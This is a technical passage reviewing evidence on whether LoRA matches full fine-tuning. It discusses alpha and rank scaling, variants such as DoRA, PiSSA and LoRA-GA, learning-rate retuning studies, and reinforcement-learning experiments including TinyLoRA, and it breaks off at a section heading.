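Biderman and colleagues eliminated a nine-point gap on programming questions by changing their scaling factor and adapting one more matrix per layer, while keeping the rank the same. A reported gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning can therefore come from poor settings as well as from low rank. Some researchers have studied how alpha and the learning rate should change with the rank. Others have published modified versions of LoRA that score closer to full fine-tuning, but plain LoRA might have done as well with better settings.

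### How alpha and rank interact

LoRA scales the product BA by alpha/r, so with alpha fixed, each rank-one component of BA is scaled down 16 times more at rank 256 than at rank 16. The larger number of components makes up for this while they all change the model's weights in the same direction. Once they learn different patterns, each pattern needs much larger entries in A and B to have the same effect, so a high rank may bring little benefit in a limited number of training steps.

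With plain gradient descent, the handicap is there from the first step. The first change to the matrix is proportional to s²GAᵀA, where s is the multiplier and G is the full gradient. AᵀA is a sum over the r rows of A, so it grows in proportion to r. With s = alpha/r, the change is proportional to alpha²/r, so a rank-256 adapter moves a sixteenth as far as a rank-16 adapter with the same alpha. In 2023, Damjan Kalajdzievski proposed rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides alpha by √r instead of r. This makes s² equal to alpha²/r, which cancels the growth of AᵀA, so the first step has the same size at every rank.

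The calculation is different for Adam, which rescales gradients, so each entry of B first moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. Dividing by r then keeps the first change to the weights the same size at any rank, whereas dividing by √r would make it four times as large at rank 256 as at rank 16. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves at different ranks so close that they worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. The curves for ranks 16 and 256 separated only later in training.

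Another common rule sets alpha to twice the rank, as Biderman and colleagues did in their revision. The table compares the multipliers under the three rules, with alpha chosen so that they are equal at rank 16.

| Rule | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha fixed at 32, divided by r | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Alpha fixed at 8, divided by √r | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alpha of 2r, divided by r | 2 | 2 | 2 |

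The experiments seem to conflict on the best alpha. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues got better results with an alpha of 512 than with 32, while Thinking Machines used 32 at every rank and could not improve on it.

### Why four settings reduce to two

Four settings control how the adapter starts and how fast it changes: alpha, the typical size of A's starting entries, the learning rate for A and the learning rate for B. Thinking Machines show that under Adam only two combinations of them matter. Take any positive numbers p and q and make these changes:

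- Multiply A's starting entries and A's learning rate by p.
- Multiply B's learning rate by q.
- Divide alpha by pq.

Because Adam's steps do not depend on the overall size of the gradients, A stays exactly p times as large as in the original run, and B stays q times as large. The product BA is then pq times as large, the smaller alpha cancels this, and the model makes the same predictions at every step. (The result is exact if the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero is itself zero. Weight decay would need adjusting too.)

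These changes leave two quantities unaltered, and those two determine how the model learns:

- **Alpha × A's starting size × B's learning rate** sets the size of the first changes to the model.
- **A's starting size ÷ A's learning rate** is roughly the number of steps before A differs substantially from its random start.

With p and q set to 4, a rank-256 run with an alpha of 512 and a learning rate of η is equivalent to one with an alpha of 32, a learning rate of 4η, and starting entries in A four times the usual size. An ordinary run with an alpha of 32 and a learning rate of 4η would therefore differ from it only in A's starting size. Most of the dispute over alpha is about the learning rate. The remaining question is how long A should stay close to its random start, since a high alpha with a suitably lower learning rate keeps it there longer. Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software,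 recommends a higher alpha at high ranks, and Thinking Machines interpret this advice in the same way.

A comparison of alphas can therefore mislead if the range of learning rates is too narrow. A run with an alpha of 32 needs sixteen times the learning rate of a run with an alpha of 512 to make equally large first changes to the weights. If the search doesn't include rates that high, the lower alpha will look worse than it is, which may explain part of Biderman and colleagues' result.

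The learning rate may not explain all of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, tuning alpha brought LoRA closer to full fine-tuning than tuning the learning rate did. With a higher alpha and a low learning rate, LoRA's A matrix changes slowly, which may help on some tasks, although Thinking Machines saw no benefit on theirs.

### How four modified versions work

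DoRA, PiSSA, LoRA+ and LoRA-GA, all published in 2024, each target a different weakness of plain LoRA.

DoRA separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction. In plain LoRA, the product BA has to change both at once. DoRA instead computes each column of the new matrix as

new column = m × v / |v|

where v is the corresponding column of W + (alpha/r)BA, |v| is its length, and m is a trainable number that starts at the column's original length. The adapter then controls only the direction and m controls the length. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix this adds 4,096 trainable numbers, about 3% of a rank-16 adapter. Changing the lengths rescales the columns of W itself, so DoRA's total update need not have low rank.

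PiSSA targets plain LoRA's slow start from random numbers and zeros. It works as follows:

1. Split W into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, and add up the r largest.
2. Write that sum as a product B₀A₀, and use B₀ and A₀ as the adapter's starting values.
3. Freeze the remainder, W − B₀A₀, so that the whole still equals W at the start.
4. Train A and B as usual.

PiSSA trains the strongest existing components of the matrix. Its update, BA − B₀A₀, can have rank up to 2r, while plain LoRA's update has rank at most r.

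LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A because a shared rate low enough for A may be too low for B. Each number that A outputs is a sum over thousands of inputs, so small changes to A's entries add up to a large effect, while each output of B is a sum over only r numbers.

However, Thinking Machines' invariance implies that LoRA+ is equivalent to plain LoRA with a higher alpha. Under Adam, a run with an alpha of 32 and a learning rate for B sixteen times that for A is identical to a plain run with an alpha of 512 and A's learning rate for both matrices. A thorough search over alpha and the learning rate would therefore find any result that LoRA+ can achieve.

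LoRA-GA initialises the adapter to make its first step resemble a step of full fine-tuning, since a random A captures very little of the gradient. Before the main run, it computes the full gradient on some training data and splits it into rank-one pieces, each with an input pattern and an output direction. A starts with the input patterns of the r largest pieces, and B starts with the output directions of the next r. As in PiSSA, the method subtracts the adapter's initial contribution from the frozen weights, so the model's predictions do not change at the start.

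A and B use different pieces of the gradient because LoRA's first step is proportional to GAᵀA + BBᵀG. The term with A reproduces pieces 1 to r, and the term with B reproduces pieces r + 1 to 2r. Together they give the best possible rank-2r approximation of the full gradient, but only at the start of training. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* found that the eight largest gradient directions of an attention matrix in Llama-3-8B shifted considerably within 50 steps.

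*Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* proposes GDLoRA, one of two methods from 2026 that partly abandon the low-rank restriction. GDLoRA trains an ordinary adapter and also changes the weights that LoRA would freeze. At each step it finds the part of the full gradient that uses none of A's input patterns and none of B's output directions, and applies that part directly to W. It uses plain gradient descent for this, so it does not need Adam's two averages for every weight in W. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B took 21.6 GB of memory, compared with 20.4 GB for LoRA and 61.8 GB for full fine-tuning. But because GDLoRA changes whole weight matrices, the user cannot store each customised model as a small adapter.

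*Hybrid-LoRA* (Zhang, Zhu and Lee, 2026) fully fine-tunes some matrices, containing up to 10% of the eligible weights, and uses LoRA for the rest. The method first trains adapters everywhere for 500 steps and estimates how strongly each one affects the loss on held-out data. It then fully fine-tunes the matrices whose adapters have the least effect. This assumes that a weak effect means LoRA cannot adapt the matrix well, but it could also mean that the matrix does not need to change. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with reinforcement learning, using one fixed learning rate for LoRA and another for full fine-tuning.

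### Recent papers that still find plain LoRA behind

In *LoRA-GA²*, He and Fan (2026) report some of the largest recent gaps on Llama 3 models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA, or on a similar number of programming examples, and averaged three runs. The table gives some of their scores in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.69 | 51.63 |
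| Plain LoRA | 67.78 | 43.09 |
| Rank-stabilised LoRA | 68.36 | 45.78 |
| DoRA | 69.17 | 43.70 |
| PiSSA | 68.56 | 44.10 |
| LoRA+ | 71.29 | 44.51 |
| LoRA-GA | 71.39 | 43.29 |
| LoRA-GA² | 73.94 | 49.85 |

In He and Fan's experiments, plain LoRA scored 5.91 points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K and 8.54 below on HumanEval. They report no search over learning rates, only a single rate of 0.00005, which is low for LoRA. They used rank 8 and adapted only the attention matrices, a choice that hurt LoRA in earlier experiments. For their own method, they did tune the size of the starting values.

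The table itself contains evidence that plain LoRA could have done better. At a single rank, rank-stabilised LoRA is simply plain LoRA with a larger alpha. LoRA+ is also equivalent to a larger alpha, and He and Fan used no weight decay, which could have upset the equivalence. The best results from these two rows reduce the gap to 2.40 points on GSM8K and 5.85 on HumanEval. On these figures, a change of alpha alone accounts for more than half of the mathematics gap and about a third of the programming gap. (The programming estimate is rough, because the rank-stabilised runs had a standard deviation of 2.8 points and 8.54 points is only 14 of HumanEval's 164 problems.)

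LoRA-GA² recovers still more of the gap without full-rank updates. It trains the whole model for 64 steps, records the average gradient, and restores the original weights. It then uses that gradient to choose each adapter's starting values and its rank, which ranges from 4 to 32 around a reference of 8. It slightly beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K and came within 1.78 points of it on HumanEval. Good low-rank updates therefore existed for these tasks, but plain LoRA did not reach them in one epoch.

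When He and Fan kept every rank at 8 but used their special starting values, the model scored 72.40 on GSM8K and 48.88 on HumanEval. When they varied the ranks but dropped the special starting values, it scored 68.92 and 48.37. The starting values mattered most for mathematics, while either change alone recovered most of the programming gap.

*Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* tuned the learning rate separately for plain LoRA. With Llama-3-8B, rank-8 LoRA scored 67.51 on mathematics, compared with 70.63 for full fine-tuning. The paper trained every method on about 10,000 examples and tried the same six learning rates for each, from 0.00001 to 0.0001. This range probably suited full fine-tuning better, because LoRA's best rate is often above 0.0001.

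The limited range may have done little harm in this case, however. If the search had stopped well below LoRA's best rate, a larger alpha should have helped, because it also increases the first changes to the model. Yet rank-stabilised LoRA scored 67.32, no better than plain LoRA. Raising the rank had a much larger effect:

| Method | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 67.51 | 69.67 | 70.80 |
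| GDLoRA | 70.01 | 71.96 | 72.81 |

At rank 32, plain LoRA scored slightly above full fine-tuning, even with adapters on only three of the four attention matrices. The gap at rank 8 therefore looks like a real effect of low rank, though a modest increase in rank removed it. GDLoRA beat full fine-tuning by about 2 points at rank 32, so full fine-tuning did not reach the best score the model could get with these data.

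Other papers do not retrain all their baselines. In *CORA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their method beats LoRA on commonsense and programming tests with far fewer trainable parameters. They took some baseline scores from earlier publications and reproduced others, so part of the apparent improvement may come from differences between set-ups.

### What happened when ten versions were retuned

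*Learning Rate Matters*, from February 2026, tests whether modified versions beat a well-tuned LoRA. It first audits 64 papers on modified versions, 54 from major conferences and journals and 10 prominent or recent preprints. Fewer than 30% tuned the learning rate, and 46 reported results at a fixed rate. Only one searched over the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. Many of the papers that did some tuning reported only the best score, so readers could not check whether the search had covered each method's best setting.

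The paper then retunes plain LoRA and nine modified versions, including DoRA, PiSSA and LoRA-GA but not LoRA+, on Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. The tasks cover mathematics, programming, commonsense questions and following instructions. The paper tests four learning rates for every factor of ten, over ranges wide enough to include each method's best rate, and always sets alpha equal to the rank.

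Some of the Gemma-3-1B results on mathematics show how the choice of learning rate can determine the outcome of a comparison. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00006 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 9.6 |

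At the lowest of these rates, PiSSA scores almost 5 points higher than plain LoRA, but at 0.001 plain LoRA scores more than 4 points higher than PiSSA. When each method is run at its best rate, all three are within 0.4 points of one another.

The other experiments gave similar results. All ten methods peaked within 0.84 points of one another on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, and LoRA-GA was only 0.02 points behind the best. Plain LoRA and four modified versions differed by 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on programming with Llama-2-7B, and by 1.81 on mathematics with the 13-billion-weight model. By comparison, PiSSA's original paper had reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K, and DoRA's an improvement of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

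The small differences between methods depended on the rank. With Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, PiSSA scored up to 1.67 points below plain LoRA at ranks up to 32, but 0.33 points above it at rank 256. DoRA's largest gain was at rank 8, about 1 point on both mathematics and programming. *Learning Rate Matters* also acknowledges that a few methods have beaten LoRA in comparisons with broad tuning searches. One is LoRA-One, which also starts from the full gradient and has a reported gain of about 2% on Llama models.

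The paper attributes the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along any one direction is roughly a parabola. If its curvature is λ, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηλ|. At η = 1/λ, one step reaches the minimum. Between 1/λ and 2/λ, each step overshoots but still ends closer, and above 2/λ each step ends further away. The direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for the whole model. That curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

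The adapter's starting values strongly affect this curvature. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the model's output and the loss is flat in those directions. PiSSA starts with large entries in both matrices, so a step of the same size changes the output much more. *Learning Rate Matters* measured the curvature for the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B at the start of training and compared it with the best learning rates.

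| Version | Curvature relative to plain LoRA | Best learning rate relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA (starts from the smallest pieces of W) | about 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times | 10 times lower |
| LoRA-GA | up to 100 times | 18.2 times lower |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but the sizes match closely only for PiSSA. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, and the paper measured curvature only at the start of training, so the theory is a rough guide to where to begin a learning-rate search. It also explains why a shared low learning rate favours versions such as PiSSA and LoRA-GA, whose best rates are lower.

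The ten versions of LoRA performed similarly, but all of them could still fall short of full fine-tuning by the same amount. Their similarity does change how to read papers in which a modified version closes part of the gap. If plain LoRA would have reached the same score at a better learning rate, that part of the gap came from tuning and not from low rank. However, the retuned tasks used at most about 100,000 training examples, so they are weak evidence about the much larger gaps that Biderman and colleagues found after training on billions of tokens.

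### Repeated runs on a classification task

The learning rate can also determine whether LoRA or full fine-tuning does better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the October 2026 study with 15 runs per method on recognising unsafe prompts, repeated its comparison of the two on a 400-million-weight model after tuning the learning rate for each method. The task involves no mathematics or programming, so the result is useful mainly as evidence about sensitivity to settings.

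The first comparison, which full fine-tuning won by 84.63% to 82.57%, used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The study then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rates, so the tenfold ratio was right but both rates were too high. On the validation data, this lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. At five times the original rates, LoRA fell to 68.0% while full fine-tuning still scored 83.2%.

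The scaling factor may have contributed. The study used rank-stabilised scaling with an alpha of 64 at rank 16, which gives a multiplier of 16. It followed the ratio of learning rates used by Biderman and colleagues, but their revision used a multiplier of 2. A larger multiplier makes the first changes to the model larger and usually needs a lower learning rate.

With the better learning rates, 15 new runs of each method averaged 84.45% for LoRA and 84.07% for full fine-tuning. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from zero to a LoRA lead of 0.75 points, well within the 2-point margin set in advance for equivalence. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. At the original rate, three of the 15 LoRA runs had scored only between 77.7% and 80.7%. The poor learning rate had therefore caused both the gap and much of the apparent randomness.

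Careful tuning does not always remove the gap, even on classification. *Task Format* describes an earlier comparison by Chen et al. (2022), which used 10 to 20 runs and chose models on separate data. LoRA still scored 0.7 to 1.9 points below full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

The gap can also depend on what the training answers contain. *Task Format* trained a second model of the same size that generates text, at the original learning rates. When the training answers gave only a verdict, full fine-tuning scored 2.65 points higher than LoRA. When they also included a one-sentence reason after the verdict, LoRA improved by 4.0 points and the two methods scored almost the same, at 82.7% and 82.6%. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length did not help LoRA, so the improvement came from the content of the reasons, not just the extra tokens.

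## Reinforcement-learning experiments

In supervised fine-tuning, a model must learn the wording of every example answer as well as what makes it correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it has much less to learn, because the only outside information is whether each of its own answers passed a check. Thinking Machines therefore expected very small adapters to be enough, and found that LoRA at rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. Later experiments have improved a model's scores by training as few as 13 parameters, but in others LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning or failed completely at some settings.

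### How a model learns from checked answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a close relative. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, and one training step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities. Each answer is one episode.
2. A program compares the final result with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
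3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.)
4. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

If 8 of 32 answers to a problem are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 32 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

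The check does not show where an answer went wrong. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useful step becomes more likely only because it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones over many attempts.

### Why an episode carries about one bit

A supervised example of a thousand tokens can give a model something like a thousand bits to learn. Thinking Machines argue that a policy-gradient episode gives it about one bit, however long the answer is. The update from one episode is

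G = S × advantage

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole answer. The model could compute S without any checker, so S alone contains no information about which answers are correct. Everything the episode reveals about the reward function R has to come through the advantage. In the notation of information theory:

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, advantage; R) = I(advantage; R | S) ≤ H(advantage)

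Here I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information X contains about Y, H is entropy, and all quantities are conditional on the training so far. The first step holds because calculating G from S and the advantage cannot add information. The equality holds because S alone contains no information about R. The last step holds because a quantity cannot contain more information than its entropy. If the advantage can take B values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits. With pass-or-fail rewards, this limit is one bit per episode.

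In Thinking Machines' experiment on MATH, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At most one bit of information per attempt gives a maximum of 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, could store almost 20 times that amount. Thinking Machines make the same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone on 5.3 million episodes, and predict that LoRA could reproduce the result.

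Each episode supplies at most one bit, and most supply less. A result carries a full bit if the model solves the problem half the time, 0.47 bits on average if it solves the problem one time in ten, and none if it never succeeds.

The limit also depends on the training method. Thinking Machines note that methods that train a model to predict its environment could teach it far more per episode. The same goes for methods that give feedback on every token, such as SRPO.

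A more serious limitation is that the argument bounds how much the model can learn about the reward, but not how large or complicated a weight change the model needs to use what it has learned. For example, a single bit could tell a model to answer in French instead of English, but the argument does not imply that a rank-1 update could make that change, or that training would find such an update. Only experiments can settle those questions.

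Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, add a reason why the rest of the text does not use up the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers on every pass through the problems, which adds up to a lot of text. But incidental wording appears about equally often in right and wrong answers, so its effects tend to cancel. Supervised training treats every example as correct, so the model has to learn both the reasoning and the wording, with no signal to separate them.

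### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines first tested the prediction on GSM8K and MATH with the Llama-3.1-8B base model. They avoided Qwen models here because Qwen's pretraining data included text that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. They tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full fine-tuning. LoRA reached the same best accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, and performed well across a wider range of learning rates. As in supervised training, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

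They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of about 103,000 problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, the training curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams were similar. With both methods, answers grew longer during training, and the models began to check their work and backtrack from mistakes.

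These are strong results for LoRA because the learning rates were tuned separately. But Thinking Machines say the match holds only within the noise of reinforcement learning, and they show it in plots without a table of repeated runs, so a consistent difference of one or two points could go unnoticed. On MATH, adapters on attention alone also did worse than adapters on the MLP, even though capacity should not have been a problem.

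### Thirteen trained numbers

Ordinary LoRA cannot go below about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-weight model. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed TinyLoRA to go much lower. It changes a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

UΣVᵀ is the sum of the two largest rank-one pieces of W. Each P is a fixed 2 by 2 matrix of random numbers, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. TinyLoRA can therefore only recombine the two input patterns and two output directions that already matter most in each weight matrix, not learn new ones.

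Different matrices can also share the same trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices to adapt, seven in each of its 28 layers. Training 196 numbers gives each matrix its own, while with 13, about 15 matrices share each number.

Morris and colleagues trained this model for three passes over GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass. They tuned the learning rate for each adapter size and averaged three runs. The model solved 76% of the test problems before training.

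| Trained numbers | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed at least a million parameters to work well. This fits the argument that it gives the model much more to store than reinforcement learning does, but the two methods also train on answers from different sources. In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own answers, while in supervised training it copies solutions from another source, whose style may differ from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

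The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. By the one-bit argument, the 90,000 attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so training required only about 0.2% of that limit.

### Different baselines for the same model

The improvement depends on the baseline, which varies within the paper. In the experiments above, the untrained 7-billion-weight model scores 76%, and training 13 numbers adds 15 points. In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers raises the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points, and full fine-tuning reaches 91.7%.

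The second table also gives 76.0% as the untrained score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The 76% baseline may therefore be a mix-up between the two models, or it may come from a different prompt or a stricter way of reading the answers. If the true baseline was nearer 88%, supervised training with 13 trainable parameters made the model worse.

The second set of experiments is more informative because it covers six mathematics tests. Morris and colleagues followed the training settings of an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and took the untrained and full fine-tuning scores from it. The table shows average scores, with the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that each method achieved in brackets.

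| Model | Untrained | 196 numbers | 392 numbers | 100,352 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

The paper highlights the 87% figure for the Instruct model, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept only about 29% of the improvement with the same 196 trained parameters. It also fell short on larger tests. On GSM8K it scored 72.5%, against 90.2% with full fine-tuning. On MATH-500 it scored 62.0%, slightly below its untrained score, against 80.2% with full fine-tuning.

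The Instruct model had already been trained to follow instructions and had been through reinforcement learning, so it may have needed only a small adjustment. The Math model had been trained on a lot of mathematics but had much more to learn about how to answer. Still, the jump from 29% to 70% when the adapter doubled in size is surprisingly large, and an unlucky or badly tuned run at 196 may have exaggerated the difference.

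With 100,352 trainable parameters, the Math model still scored 4.5 points below full fine-tuning. A rank-1 LoRA adapter has far more parameters than this, so the result does not contradict Thinking Machines' findings. It does show that the size of the smallest adequate adapter depends heavily on the model.

### Teaching reasoning or bringing it out

Thirteen parameters are probably too few to store a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes only the style of its answers, for example by making them longer, which gives the model more space to work through the problem.

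A number stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values. When TinyLoRA trains a single such number, training can therefore produce at most 65,536 versions of the model, all fixed before it starts. Morris and colleagues found that training this one number raised GSM8K accuracy by about 4 points, by selecting a better version from that fixed set.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) selected values for one to four TinyLoRA parameters without gradients. They tried different settings and used a statistical model of the results to choose which to try next. On Qwen2.5-7B, this search raised MATH-500 accuracy by 5.8 points with one parameter and 10.3 with four, compared with 4.8 and 6.9 for GRPO.

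Their study covered ten models and found that TinyLoRA's success depends on the model family. With up to four trained numbers, GRPO improved Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues had also found that Llama needs about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five numbers and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would give a small adjustment more to bring out.

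Larger adapters still helped a great deal, even with Qwen. The table gives Kulkarni and colleagues' improvements on MATH-500 with GRPO, in percentage points.

| Model | 4 numbers | 256 numbers | LoRA at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 16.9 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.5 | 21.7 | 30.4 |

Training only 256 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B produced 59% of LoRA's improvement. Counting the possible versions of the model shows that the first few points of improvement come from abilities it already had, but this count cannot explain the rest. A rank-32 adapter for this model has 81 million parameters, which is enough to store new skills, but its size doesn't prove that it stores any.

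Kulkarni and colleagues also found that LoRA improved the Instruct version of Qwen by only 2.9 points on MATH-500. Morris and colleagues reported a 13.6-point improvement on the same test from full fine-tuning of the Instruct model, starting from a lower score. Differences in prompts, answer length and sampling could account for much of the gap between these gains. If so, part of the improvement that TinyLoRA kept may have come from learning to answer in the form the test expected.

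### An evaluation that found LoRA behind

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached a much less favourable conclusion and advised readers to stop using plain LoRA for this kind of training. They compared more than 12 methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason on solutions generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The adapters covered every attention and MLP matrix, usually at rank 32.

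The averages that Yin and colleagues print are higher than the simple means of their six test scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | Printed average | Mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

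On the printed averages, LoRA at rank 32 achieved a little under half of full fine-tuning's improvement, and LoRA at rank 1 achieved none. On the simple means, rank 32 did not improve on the untrained model, and rank 1 made it worse. DoRA, which trains the length of each column of a weight matrix separately from its direction, outperformed full fine-tuning on both measures.

A lack of capacity cannot easily explain the failure at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.2 million parameters, enough to store about 2.3 million bits. Training lasted 1,024 steps with a batch size of 128. Even if each batch held 128 problems with eight attempts each, the model made only about a million attempts, which would provide at most about a million bits of reward information. If the result is real, slow or badly tuned training is a more likely cause.

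Tuning is a serious concern because every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001, which is unlikely to suit both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It is unclear which method this favoured, since Yin and colleagues took the rate from earlier work on LoRA. They tried lower rates for LoRA but no higher ones, and halving the rate hardly changed the result.

The differences are also small compared with the noise. Four of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems. Rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, which is hard to explain by capacity. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-weight model, DoRA's lead over LoRA fell from 4.1 points to 0.2, with LoRA at 54.8 and DoRA at 55.0. They did not report full fine-tuning for that model.

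The study also bears on whether training only brings out abilities the model already has. If training only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts should hardly change. Averaged over the six tests, that share was 55.9% before training, 56.0% after LoRA, 58.5% after full fine-tuning and 61.9% after DoRA. There is therefore no sign that LoRA extended what the model could solve. Full fine-tuning and DoRA may have, but most of the tests are too small to tell.

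### Why PiSSA collapsed

PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the largest components of each weight matrix, scored almost zero. MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components, also did badly, with a printed average of 18.0. Yin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning cannot work through the largest components, which could explain PiSSA's score but does not account for MiLoRA's.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, traced much of the problem to the size of the updates. They used the same 1.5-billion-weight model and the same problems as Yin and colleagues, at rank 16. PiSSA multiplies its starting values by the square roots of the singular values, which makes its first update much larger than if it used directions of length one. A large update is risky in policy-gradient training because the model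 generates its own training data, and once it starts producing bad answers, few successes are left to train on.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping PiSSA's directions but removing the scaling, which made the collapse later and weaker. Removing the scaling from MiLoRA made it almost as stable as plain LoRA. Gradually lowering the learning rate also helped MiLoRA, but PiSSA still collapsed late in training. In supervised training, PiSSA's best learning rate is about ten times lower than plain LoRA's, so the single rate Yin and colleagues used across methods was probably far too high for PiSSA.

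The best method in this study initialised A from the same large components as PiSSA, but omitted the scaling and set B to zero at the start. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests over several runs in which the learning rate fell during training.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 62.4 | 3.0 |
| LoRA starting from unscaled large components | 65.0 | 0.6 |
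| MiLoRA | 51.7 | 1.0 |
| PiSSA | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Changing only the starting values of LoRA's matrix A improved LoRA by 2.6 points, slightly more than the 2.4 points by which full fine-tuning beat LoRA in Yin and colleagues' printed averages. The standard deviation between plain LoRA runs was also larger than this 2.4-point gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests, but it suggests that Yin and colleagues' evidence for a LoRA deficit is weak.

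*Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) repeated Yin and colleagues' set-up and found something similar. The two papers share an author. Plain LoRA scored 42.8, and a version that keeps every column of A at length one scored 44.4. Kang and colleagues say that A's usual starting values are so small that LoRA learns too slowly at an ordinary learning rate. A higher learning rate or a larger alpha might therefore have given plain LoRA some of the same benefit.

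The testing procedure also affects scores a lot. In their tests, the untrained model scored 80.9% on MATH-500 and 27.8% on Minerva, a set of harder science and mathematics questions. The same model scored 72.0% and 14.2% in Yin and colleagues' study. These differences are several times larger than the average gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### When a higher rank fails

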